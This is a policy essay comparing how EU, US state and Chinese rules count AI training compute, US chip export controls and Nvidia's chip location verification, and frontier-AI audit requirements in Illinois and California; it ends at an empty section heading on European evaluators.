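The export restrictions that China proposed in October use a parameter count of 2 trillion as one of their tests, but a model with more parameters can take less compute to train. A sparse model with 2 trillion parameters that uses only 50 billion of them on each token would take about 6×10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Our Californian model used ten times as much compute but has only a quarter of the parameters, so it would meet the Chinese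 draft's size test only if it ranked among the world's top ten.

### One model under each law

Suppose that after the main run, the Californian developer uses 2.5×10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from a score. The developer had also used another model to write some of the training data, which took 2×10^25 operations.

| What the total includes | Operations | EU threshold (10^25) | California and New York threshold (10^26) |
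|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 6×10^25 | Over | Under |
| Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 8.5×10^25 | Over | Under |
| Both, plus synthetic data | 1.05×10^26 | Over | Over |

In Europe, the model exceeds the threshold whether the synthetic data is private or public. Generating that data alone used twice the threshold amount of compute. The European Commission expects the developer to count the full 1.05×10^26 if it keeps the data private; if the data is public, the total is 8.5×10^25. In both cases, the developer must give notice before the main run ends.

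In California, reinforcement learning plainly counts, which brings the total to 8.5×10^25. Whether the law covers the model then depends on the remaining 2×10^25. A narrow reading would exclude it, counting only compute that trained this model, because the data came from a different one. A broader reading would include it under the phrase "trained using a quantity of computing power", since the developer did use that compute to train the model, if indirectly, and the law does not say that its list of activities the total "shall include" is complete. Although the text allows the narrow reading, I would not expect a cautious company to rely on it.

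New York's law uses the same wording and leaves the same gap. If neither state counts the data, the model is not a frontier model in either, and its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it. After release, a further round of reinforcement learning using slightly more than 1.5×10^25 operations would change that by taking the total past 10^26, even on the narrow reading.

Under the revoked executive order, a developer could also have questioned whether the reinforcement learning counted. The result of New York's original cost test would have depended on cloud prices. The main run took about 42 million chip-hours, which would cost $84 million at $2 an hour and $127 million at $3.

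The margin of error causes a separate problem. If an estimate of 8.5×10^25 is accurate to within 30%, the true figure could be anywhere from about 6×10^25 to 1.1×10^26. That is precise enough for the Commission, but it does not establish which side of the American threshold the model is on, even if everyone agrees to leave out the synthetic data.

### The disputed items

The table compares the rules with a common method proposed in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025).

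| Item | EU guidelines | California and New York | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Count | Count | Count, unless they only reduce risk |
| Synthetic data | Count if the data is not public | Not mentioned | Count, unless others released it openly |
| Training the parent model for distillation | Exclude | Not mentioned | Count, unless others released it openly |
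| Weights from earlier models | Count | Count the original run when the developer modifies an earlier model | Count, unless others released them openly |
| Discarded runs | Exclude if they only taught the staff something | Not mentioned | Count |
| Safety testing | Exclude | Not mentioned | Exclude if it only reduces risk |
| Answering users after release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Outside the count |

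The European Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including rejected samples. If a model writes 100 answers and the developer trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts, since the developer needed all of them to find the ten. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may be unable to tell it from other text on the internet. A company near the threshold could use this exemption by publishing its data. Compute for synthetic data counts only toward the 10^25 threshold. For the 10^23 indicator, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters.

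The European rule seems most lenient on distillation. A developer can use an enormous amount of compute to train a parent model, use that model to teach a smaller one, and leave the parent's training out of the smaller model's total. The only compute from the parent that counts toward that total is what it used to generate private training data. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose Chinese developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, excluding the cost of training R1, the stronger model that helped teach it.

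There is a reasonable case for the exclusion, because one parent may teach many smaller models, and counting all of its training compute toward each would put small, weak models above the threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest instead adjusting a smaller model's compute for the benefit it gets from the parent. They estimate that reusing a model in this way can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. With the largest adjustment, a distilled model that took 2×10^25 operations would count as 2×10^26, enough to pass the American threshold. They acknowledge that their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes, so legislators should be wary of writing a factor of ten into law.

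Developers can also start from an earlier model's weights, average several models together, or enlarge a trained model by adding parameters. The European guidelines add the compute used to produce the original weights to the new model's total. Pistillo and Villalobos would adjust further for enlargement, because enlarging a trained model can save 20% to 76% of the compute needed to train the larger model from scratch. With a 76% saving, 3×10^25 operations would achieve what normally takes 1.25×10^26.

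The American rules are harder to apply when the earlier model belongs to somebody else. Suppose a start-up slightly fine-tunes an open-weight model whose original training took 2×10^26 operations. The original run counts towards the model's total, so the modified version is apparently a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used", which suggests that the start-up is not a frontier developer. SB 1047, a California bill vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with such cases directly by covering fine-tuning that used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost over $10 million.

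It is unclear which discarded runs should count toward a model's training compute. The Commission excludes exploratory research that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it. Casper and colleagues would count abandoned branches of a project, because developers normally make a good model by training several versions and keeping the best. Their argument about selection is reasonable, and resembles the Commission's example of the 100 answers. But a laboratory's experiments often contribute to several later models, and no formula cleanly divides the compute among those models.

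None of these totals include inference, the compute a model uses to answer requests after training. In Ansari's example, a capability that needs 10^26 training operations when the model answers in one pass might need only 10^24 if the model can reason for longer or make repeated attempts. The smaller training run would fall below every threshold for systemic risk or frontier models. Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores on the Standard harness showed how much difference reasoning effort can make.

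Adding inference to the training total would be awkward because a popular model's compute count would rise every day without the model becoming more capable, and its developer could not know the final total before release. Regulators could more sensibly account for inference by testing models' capabilities at realistic levels of effort.

### Proposals for a common method

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting cost and compute. Developers would count all the money and compute they use to develop a model, apart from resources that others have made freely available and work done only to reduce risks to society. They could use reasonable estimates where exact figures are unavailable, but would have to explain every estimate and exemption in an itemised report that an auditor could check. Cost and compute would have separate thresholds, and regulators would revise the thresholds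 and the counting method regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

A developer could release a half-finished model openly, download it again and start counting from zero. To close this loophole, the authors suggest still counting the compute used for anything the same developer released in the previous six months or so. Separate thresholds prevent a developer from staying under a single limit by shifting between human-written data, which costs money but uses almost no compute, and machine-written data, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. New York's original law would not have prevented this, because a model had to exceed both limits before any duties applied.

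The main rival is a 2024 method from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include major AI companies. Casper and colleagues criticise it for excluding discarded branches and repeated calculations, which they say would let developers hide much of their work. Industry has an interest in a narrow count, but one of the critics works for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, and the other two hold fellowships from it.

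AI governance researchers Heim and Koessler recommend the industry method and would count only pre-training. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measures pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds about 1% to the total, and that repeated modifications would require endless recalculation. The 1% figure was a stronger argument in 2024, when the largest share they had found for a language model was about 14%. Developers have since moved much more of their compute into reinforcement learning. In the worked case, reinforcement learning equals 42% of pre-training, and leaving it out would omit a large part of the training that gave the model its skills.

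Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that fine-tuning has a statistically significant effect on general performance once it uses 14.4% as much compute as the original training. They recommend counting fine-tuning compute only when it exceeds 15% of the original. Developers would not have to recalculate for every small adjustment, but they would have another threshold to stay just below. Counting all the developer's own training, as Europe and the two states do, is simpler.

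### Are compute thresholds worth having?

One argument for compute thresholds is that developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no model to test. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model. Heim and Koessler add that training compute is easy to calculate, that cloud companies can help verify it, and that it rises with cost, which keeps most small companies out of scope. They conclude that a threshold should be a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, but should not determine what safeguards those models need.

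Critics reply that filtering models by compute selects the wrong ones. According to Ansari, the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between compute and risk is unstable and can run in either direction. A small model may be more dangerous than a large one. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk, but argue that a filter only needs to be good enough to trigger further scrutiny.

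How well that answer works depends on what else a law contains. The EU can exempt a large but unremarkable model from the extra duties and designate a small but dangerous one. California has no comparable way to include an individual model below 10^26. It therefore has to rely on its threshold for most of the selection, which is more than defenders of thresholds recommend.

Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Developers learn to get the same performance from less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. But training runs keep growing, so a fixed threshold covers more companies each year, including some well behind the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler put growth in training compute at about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds represents only about 20 months of growth. Pistillo and Villalobos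 reported from public data that, at the end of 2024, around 20 models appeared to have passed 10^25 and none was known to have passed 10^26.

The European Commission can amend its compute threshold without a new Act. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to change the state's definitions, but its recommendations go to the legislature and do not take effect on their own.

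The remaining objection to compute thresholds is that developers will design models to stay below them. Heim and Koessler think this is less worrying than it sounds, because cutting compute generally makes a model weaker and so less risky. That holds for a developer who trains for less time, but not for one who distils a stronger model or relies on longer reasoning, since those methods preserve capability while saving training compute.

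On balance, compute thresholds seem worth keeping as a filter, provided regulators can also act on evidence of capability. Capability tests come later, cost more and can give very different scores depending on the harness. By contrast, two authorities working from the same training records would at least start with the same number of chip-hours.

### What a shared ledger could settle

The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose could serve several authorities. The developer would list pre-training, reinforcement learning, private synthetic data, public synthetic data, parent models, reused weights, discarded runs and safety tests on separate lines, with the method and margin of error for each. Each authority would then add up the lines that count under its own law. In the worked example, the Commission would count pre-training, reinforcement learning and private synthetic data,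 while California could count two or three of these, depending on how it decided to treat synthetic data.

Authorities could remove most of the duplicated work, without changing any law, by agreeing on how to measure utilisation, treat sparse models and record integer operations. They could also ask for a tighter margin of error when a total falls close to a threshold. Complying with one of these counting rules does not breach another, and a developer unsure whether to count an item could include it and accept the extra duties.

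Verifying the ledger would be harder than keeping it. A cloud company's records can confirm how many chips ran and for how long, but may not show whether they were used to generate training data or to serve customers. The ledger would also reveal commercially sensitive facts, such as how much a developer relies on distillation, so authorities would have to protect it, and some developers would resist sending the full version abroad.

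The ledger could not settle whether synthetic data counts under the American laws, because someone with legal authority has to decide that. New York has given a new state office the power to issue regulations under the RAISE Act, according to Wiley Rein. If that office counted the data and California did not, the two states would classify the same model differently under identically worded laws. California's review could help avoid this, because the state requires the department to consider thresholds used elsewhere, how early a developer can know its status, and whether outsiders can verify that status.

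Other differences reflect choices about whom to regulate. The EU's lower threshold covers more developers, while California uses a revenue test to limit its heaviest duties to large companies. Counting a parent model's training compute towards every model distilled from it would bring in smaller products, while excluding it favours companies that distil. China's main rules apply to services offered to the public, regardless of training compute. With better accounting, each government could see how many companies its choice affects, but it would still have to decide how many to cover.

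## Chip controls and separate hardware supplies

A compute ledger starts with chips, which governments can control more easily than most other parts of AI development. Anyone with a copy of a model can send it abroad in hours, but a training cluster contains thousands of pieces of hardware that someone has to make, ship and install. The 20,000 H100s in the worked example would draw about 14 megawatts for the chips alone, so their owner could not easily hide them, and Nvidia would know how many it had sold.

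Few companies can make such chips. Nvidia designs them, contract manufacturers called foundries fabricate them, and other specialists package them. Foundries depend on specialised equipment, some of it from the Netherlands and Japan. A government with authority over one of these companies can set conditions for everyone further down the supply chain. The United States sets such conditions for foundries and packagers through the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025).

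This hold weakens when buyers can get comparable chips from suppliers outside US jurisdiction, because they can then ignore the American conditions and any monitoring that comes with American chips. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, which left 45% to other suppliers, according to an analyst at the Chinese advisory firm Hutong Research cited in The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

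### American export rules from 2022 to early 2026

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, restricted China's access to advanced chips and its ability to make them. It tightened the rules a year later. From 17 November 2023, exporters also needed a licence to supply companies outside China that were headquartered there, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Without that change, a Chinese company could have bought the chips through a foreign subsidiary. In December 2024, BIS expanded its control over goods made abroad with American technology.

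In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the weights of some closed models. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Exporters were then unsure which older requirements still applied. A year later, BIS had to confirm that the 2023 rule on Chinese-owned companies was still in force.

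The United States also loosened one control in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (BIS, 2026) limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half of what American customers receive, and requires the exporter to show that sales to China will not delay American orders. The applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places. An independent laboratory must test samples from each shipment, and the laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and be free of Chinese control.

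### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, applies separate controls to data centres that serve these companies and to shipments to five countries where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion.

| | Data centres serving Chinese companies | Shipments to five countries |
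|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Worldwide | Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil |
| What needs a licence | Supplying advanced chips to a data centre that gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP | Sending advanced chips to, or transferring them within, these countries |
| Who is exempt | Data centres, for computing used only in commercial recommender systems | Companies with a US headquarters or ultimate parent, if the required monthly reports reach BIS |

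The data-centre control also covers companies from Macau and other places under a US arms embargo. The exemption for American companies applies only to the five-country licence. An American-owned data centre in Malaysia can receive chips without that licence, but renting a large cluster to ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would still require permission. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes a separate licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved entities.

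Total processing performance, or TPP, is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. If they averaged 40% of peak speed, they would take about 386 days to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach the American threshold of 10^26. Modest projects are possible within the limit, but training a frontier model is impractical.

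BIS can also act after the original sale. A data centre that bought its chips legally needs a licence if it later starts providing this much computing to Chinese companies. Those already doing so have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get one. Exporters must collect records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about the prohibited use.

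The rule could even affect our Californian developer. Holland & Knight quote a passage in which BIS extends the control to data centres whose non-Chinese customers train models for Chinese companies or provide models to them. A developer that rents a large overseas cluster and sells through a Chinese partner might be such a customer.

It is less clear that BIS has the legal power to do all this. The agency previously advised that renting out computing capacity was not subject to export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. The outcome of a court challenge could therefore depend on whether the agency is still regulating exports or has begun regulating a foreign service.

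The next day, China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction" in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" here refers to American control over dealings between Chinese companies and businesses in other countries. A summit between Trump and Xi Jinping on 19 November produced no breakthrough on chips, although both sides promised more cooperation on AI. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. China could retaliate with its controls on rare earths and other critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's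 best option to contain chip row*.

### China's restrictions and its own production

China has also restricted American chips. By early November, it was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s to enter the mainland from Hong Kong, according to a Reuters report cited by The Straits Times. Beijing has urged Chinese companies to use domestic processors, although several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s in recent months, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

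This trade can stop quickly. Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending 25 October 2026. On 17 November it said it was no longer shipping them to China. It gave no public reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

The stock in Hong Kong is large compared with what Chinese companies can rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that by the end of 2026 these companies would have access to overseas computing equal to about one million H100s. An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so Beijing was holding back roughly 60% as much computing power as its companies could get from foreign data centres. It is evidently acting on its reluctance to depend on American chips.

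Chinese manufacturers cannot yet fill that gap. SMIC, the country's leading foundry, had a monthly capacity equivalent to about 1.12 million eight-inch wafers by late September, about 10% more than a year earlier, according to Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026). That figure covers all its chips, so it is a poor guide to AI chip output. The Straits Times reports that SMIC was already running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

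Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system rivals an Nvidia system with 72 processors on some measures, but it costs about $8 million and uses up scarce domestic chips. Chinese processors are already more useful for inference than for large training runs, which need more equipment working together. Analysts quoted by Global Times, a state-run newspaper, say Huawei and Cambricon chips can handle many inference tasks.

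### How a chip reports its location

On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Nvidia introduced the software in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. The process, as described by 聯合新聞網's *防走私！輝達加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向* and CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), has five steps:

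1. Nvidia places a digital certificate in each data-centre chip during manufacture.
2. The data-centre operator installs a small program on the server containing the chip.
3. The program collects readings of power use, temperature, hardware condition, system configuration and network delay.
4. The system signs the readings with the chip's certificate and sends them to a service that Nvidia runs.
5. Nvidia's service checks the signed data, and the operator can use the result to show BIS auditors that the chip is at its authorised site.

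The signature is good evidence of which chip took part, because a forger would need the secret key behind the certificate. The chip's location is inferred partly from the network delay. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a chip responds to a trusted server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal can have travelled at most 1,000 kilometres each way. The chip cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 26 milliseconds. A slow response proves much less, since the chip could be nearby on a congested network.

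This reasoning assumes that the operator cannot falsify the measurement. If a program on the operator's server measures the delay, a dishonest operator might alter the reading before the system signs it. Physical checks are therefore still useful. Nvidia will continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery, according to TASS's *Nvidia commits to safeguards*.

Location data can help detect smuggling. Excélsior's *Nvidia vigilará sus chips en el extranjero para evitar contrabando hacia China* relays a Wall Street Journal allegation that Megaspeed, a Singapore company, helped move about $12 billion of Nvidia chips to China between March 2024 and June 2025. A chip that stopped reporting would give inspectors a reason to visit, though it would not tell them where the chip had gone. Location data does little about remote access, because a Chinese company can rent a chip that is in the right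 building in Malaysia. BIS has to rely on customer records to detect such rentals.

The software also provides only some of the data needed to calculate total compute. Certificates and regular readings can show how many chips ran and for how long, and power use gives a rough idea of how heavily they were used. But the readings listed above don't include a count of operations. A chip could in principle keep a signed count of its own operations, which would remove much of the uncertainty about utilisation. An inspector would still need the operator's job logs to connect those operations to a particular model.

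Nvidia's requirement is a company policy, and Congress has yet to write the wider rules into law. The Chip Security Act, introduced in 2025, proposed compulsory location checks for controlled chips. The Remote Access Security Act was still a proposal when WilmerHale wrote in November. Another pending bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Any of these bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass will lapse in January 2027, although Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, expects bipartisan support for chip legislation in the next Congress. Nvidia supports writing the remote-access rules into law. It also wants Congress and the administration to decide which chips may go to countries of concern, and how many, according to TNOnline's *Nvidia reforça controle de exportações de chips*.

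### The back-door dispute

Chinese regulators had raised the problem well before Nvidia made tracking compulsory for any customer. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged back doors in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market. A back door is a hidden means of reaching or controlling a device. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors and argued that back doors would create weaknesses that hackers could exploit. The regulator published no technical proof that the H20 contained a back door.

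Fleet Intelligence does much less than the regulator feared. It is software on the customer's server that reports a chip's location without built-in GPS, and it has no switch for disabling the chip remotely. But a Chinese buyer would have trouble confirming that the chip had no other controls. The buyer would need to inspect the chip's design and low-level software, and later updates could still add controls.

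American officials can trust the reports because Nvidia issues the certificates, runs the checking service and is subject to American law. Each of these facts also gives Chinese officials a reason to distrust the chip. If the US government can require Nvidia to report a chip's location, they have to consider what else it might require. Making the certificate harder to tamper with would give BIS stronger evidence, but it would not reassure a buyer who distrusts Nvidia.

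If Huawei supplied the certificates, the United States would presumably distrust them. BIS will not accept a Chinese-controlled laboratory even to confirm the speed of an H200, so it is unlikely to accept a Huawei server's certificate of where a cluster is or what it has been used for. Each country could end up with strong evidence about its own chips that the other refuses to use.

### Leverage and substitution

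Export controls let the supplier set terms for buyers who have no good alternative, but they also give those buyers and their government a reason to pay for one. Both effects are visible in China, but they work at different speeds.

The immediate effect favours Washington. Overseas data centres provided roughly 30% of the computing power available to Chinese AI companies, according to Hutong Research. Within days of the November rule, Tencent said that reduced access could delay a future AI model, and Alibaba said it might scale back its long-term data-centre expansion. Bankers had paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance. The paused loan is stronger evidence than the statements from Tencent and Alibaba, which have an interest in looser rules, but nobody has yet measured a slowdown.

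The United States can also exert this pressure at fairly low cost to American companies while other customers are waiting for chips. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue next year by $44 billion to $62 billion, according to UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China*. But Nvidia's Colette Kress said strong demand elsewhere would prevent any effect on total revenue. If that demand weakened, the controls would cost American companies more.

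Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that excluding American chipmakers helps their Chinese competitors. He has a commercial interest, but Chinese officials' behaviour supports part of his case. An anonymous adviser to the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs gave China time to develop its own industry. Chinese companies that can no longer rent Nvidia chips are more likely to buy Huawei's, which brings Huawei money and gives engineers experience with its software.

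It is hard to tell how much of this substitution the controls caused. China had pursued self-reliance for years, and it withheld approval for H200s that Washington was willing to let it buy. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, says China had largely refused the H200 before Nvidia stopped shipping it. Relaxing the controls would therefore not necessarily restore American influence. Tightening them adds to demand for Chinese chips, but a foundry at 98% of capacity cannot quickly make many more.

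The evidence suggests that American leverage is still strong over large training runs but weaker over inference. It will probably decline as Chinese production grows. How fast depends heavily on China's access to chipmaking equipment, which the United States and its allies also restrict. An industry expert quoted by Global Times says the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, remain a bottleneck.

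Washington has used this leverage mainly to control who gets computing power. The November rule sets conditions on ownership, location and customers, but does not require developers to test models for dangerous capabilities or submit to audits. The United States could add these requirements to licences, but they would apply only to companies still willing to depend on American chips.

### What two supplies would mean for a shared register

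A compute register would list large clusters, their owners, locations and capacity, and perhaps their main users. Parts of one already exist. The November rule requires monthly reports for the US-company exemption to identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). An international register could combine such records if governments agreed to share them.

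Different chips alone would not prevent this. TPP can describe a Huawei processor as well as an Nvidia one, and it is a better unit than the number of chips, which would make a CloudMatrix 384 look more than five times as large as the 72-processor Nvidia system it roughly matches. The register would also have to distinguish capacity from use, since TPP measures how fast a cluster could work, while compute laws are based on the number of operations it actually performed.

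Missing entries would be harder to deal with. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8×10^25 operations on Nvidia chips abroad, and its partner trains it further with another 3×10^25 on Huawei chips in China. The total exceeds the American threshold of 10^26, but neither part does. If each government keeps its own register and shares nothing, neither could tell from its records that the total had passed the threshold.

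Chinese operators would also have good reason to leave Nvidia chips out of a shared register. An entry could reveal a smuggled chip, its supplier or a rental arrangement that BIS wants to stop. Even a company willing to disclose its training compute for safety purposes might refuse if it could lose its hardware as a result. A register used by both countries would probably need enforceable limits on sharing data with export-control officials, but the US government would be reluctant to ignore evidence of smuggling.

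Authorities could rely less on data reported by the chips if they also checked electricity records and inspected buildings. Metering electricity does not require a certificate from Nvidia or Huawei, but it gives only a rough estimate of computing, because chips differ in how much they do with each unit of power and a busy inference centre can use as much electricity as a training cluster. Inspectors could use electricity records to find large clusters missing from the register, but they would need records from inside the data centre to tell whether a cluster had trained a frontier model.

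## Who may audit a developer and whose audit counts

An authority that cannot enter a data centre itself has to rely on someone who can, usually an auditor who reads a company's records in private and reports a conclusion. One organisation may both audit a company and evaluate its models. The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for an "external auditor or evaluator", which suggests that either is enough.

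### The audit chain

Suppose an American firm audits our Californian developer and finds that it followed its safety plan. Before the European AI Office could rely on that finding, it would need all of the following:

1. **A requirement.** The auditor needs something to check the company against. A report on whether the developer followed its safety plan would not answer a Chinese regulator's question about training data.
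2. **A method.** Without a shared one, "complied" could mean that the auditor traced 500 decisions through the records or that it interviewed two managers.
3. **A competent auditor.** A firm that is good at checking passwords and access logs may be unable to judge whether a hacking test was any good.
4. **An accreditor.** The AI Office cannot examine every American audit firm, so it needs a body it trusts to vouch for them.
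5. **Access.** The auditor has to see the model or the records that bear on the requirement. If a government forbids foreigners to see them, only domestic auditors can do the work.
6. **A report.** A home authority that receives a heavily redacted report may be able to ask for more. A foreign one usually has to work with what it gets.
7. **An authority that can rely on it.** The AI Office could believe every word of the report and still lack the legal power to accept it in place of its own procedure.

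If any of these is missing, the audit report counts only in its home jurisdiction. Of these, method and accreditation are the least developed for frontier AI, and existing laws deal with them very unevenly.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | What becomes public | After a bad report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | All materials reasonably necessary, unredacted | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek penalties for the underlying violations |
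| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer, if it wants an audit | No guaranteed access, but the auditor must report gaps | Details of the auditor, but not its findings | No automatic consequence; a court may consider the audit |
| European Union | The developer, or the Commission for its own evaluations | Adequate access under the code of practice; the Commission can demand more | Summaries, where needed to reduce risk | The Commission can require changes or restrict the model |
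| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | Nothing required | A board committee should see that the company fixes the problem |
| China | The provider, which may assess itself | Regulators can inspect training data and algorithms | A list of registered services | Regulators can hold up registration or order corrections |

### Illinois requires the audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety laws for large developers, but Illinois was the first state to require a yearly independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

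The developer may pay the auditor, but payment cannot depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier safety, though no state body certifies this. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a fairly settled meaning for company accounts but very little settled meaning for frontier AI, so the first few auditors will probably do much to define it.

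A clean report will also mean different things for different developers, because the auditor checks each developer against a plan that the developer wrote. The plan has to address ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, but the developer sets the thresholds, and a lax plan is easier to follow than a strict one. A foreign authority would have to read the plan to know how much assurance a clean report gives.

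The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and security details, and it only has to send the state the redacted copy. A bad report carries no penalty in itself, but the auditor must describe any material deviation, and a developer violates the Act by breaking its own plan, so the attorney general could build much of a case from the report. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum is 0.6% of $500 million, the revenue threshold for the audit duty.

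Illinois can accept only federal rules in place of its own. Its emergency management agency may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose requirements for audits and incident reports are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that follows the designated rules then counts as complying with the Act, and one that breaks them counts as violating it. The Act does not allow this for Californian or European rules. An auditor could reuse its working papers from a European audit, but the report would still have to meet every Illinois requirement.

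### California regulates the auditors

California has done nearly the reverse. Under SB 813, the state will decide who is fit to audit AI, but the law expressly leaves developers free not to hire an auditor. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, presents the law as a response to federal inaction.

*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence from the companies they assess, and must write procedures for suspending them, for instance over conflicts of interest or cybersecurity lapses. This comes close to accreditation, which Illinois lacks, and an auditor working in Illinois could reasonably offer a Californian designation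 as evidence of competence.

The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts an audit of the AI controls needed to comply with Californian law must register. Registration proves less than designation, and the state must publish a disclaimer that it does not endorse the registered auditors. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from reviewing their own work and from assigning anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the matter under audit. An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version bars individuals from seeking a job there only while they are working on the audit.

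Under AB 1405, the audit report goes to the company, and no one is required to publish it. The report must describe the audit's limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access, which a second authority would want to know about. Licensed accountants can satisfy the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards. That should help large accounting firms enter the market, although following those standards does not make an auditor competent to test models.

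The final version of SB 813 gives developers less reason to buy an audit than an early version would have. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), under the early version courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to a lawsuit but doesn't decide it.

Of the two states' laws, SB 813 is more open to outside evidence. As far as practicable, the agency must allow reports prepared for substantially similar requirements if they also meet California's. The clause is not limited to American reports, so a European evaluation might qualify. But California does not yet require developers to submit anything that a European report could replace.

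### Outside evaluators in Europe

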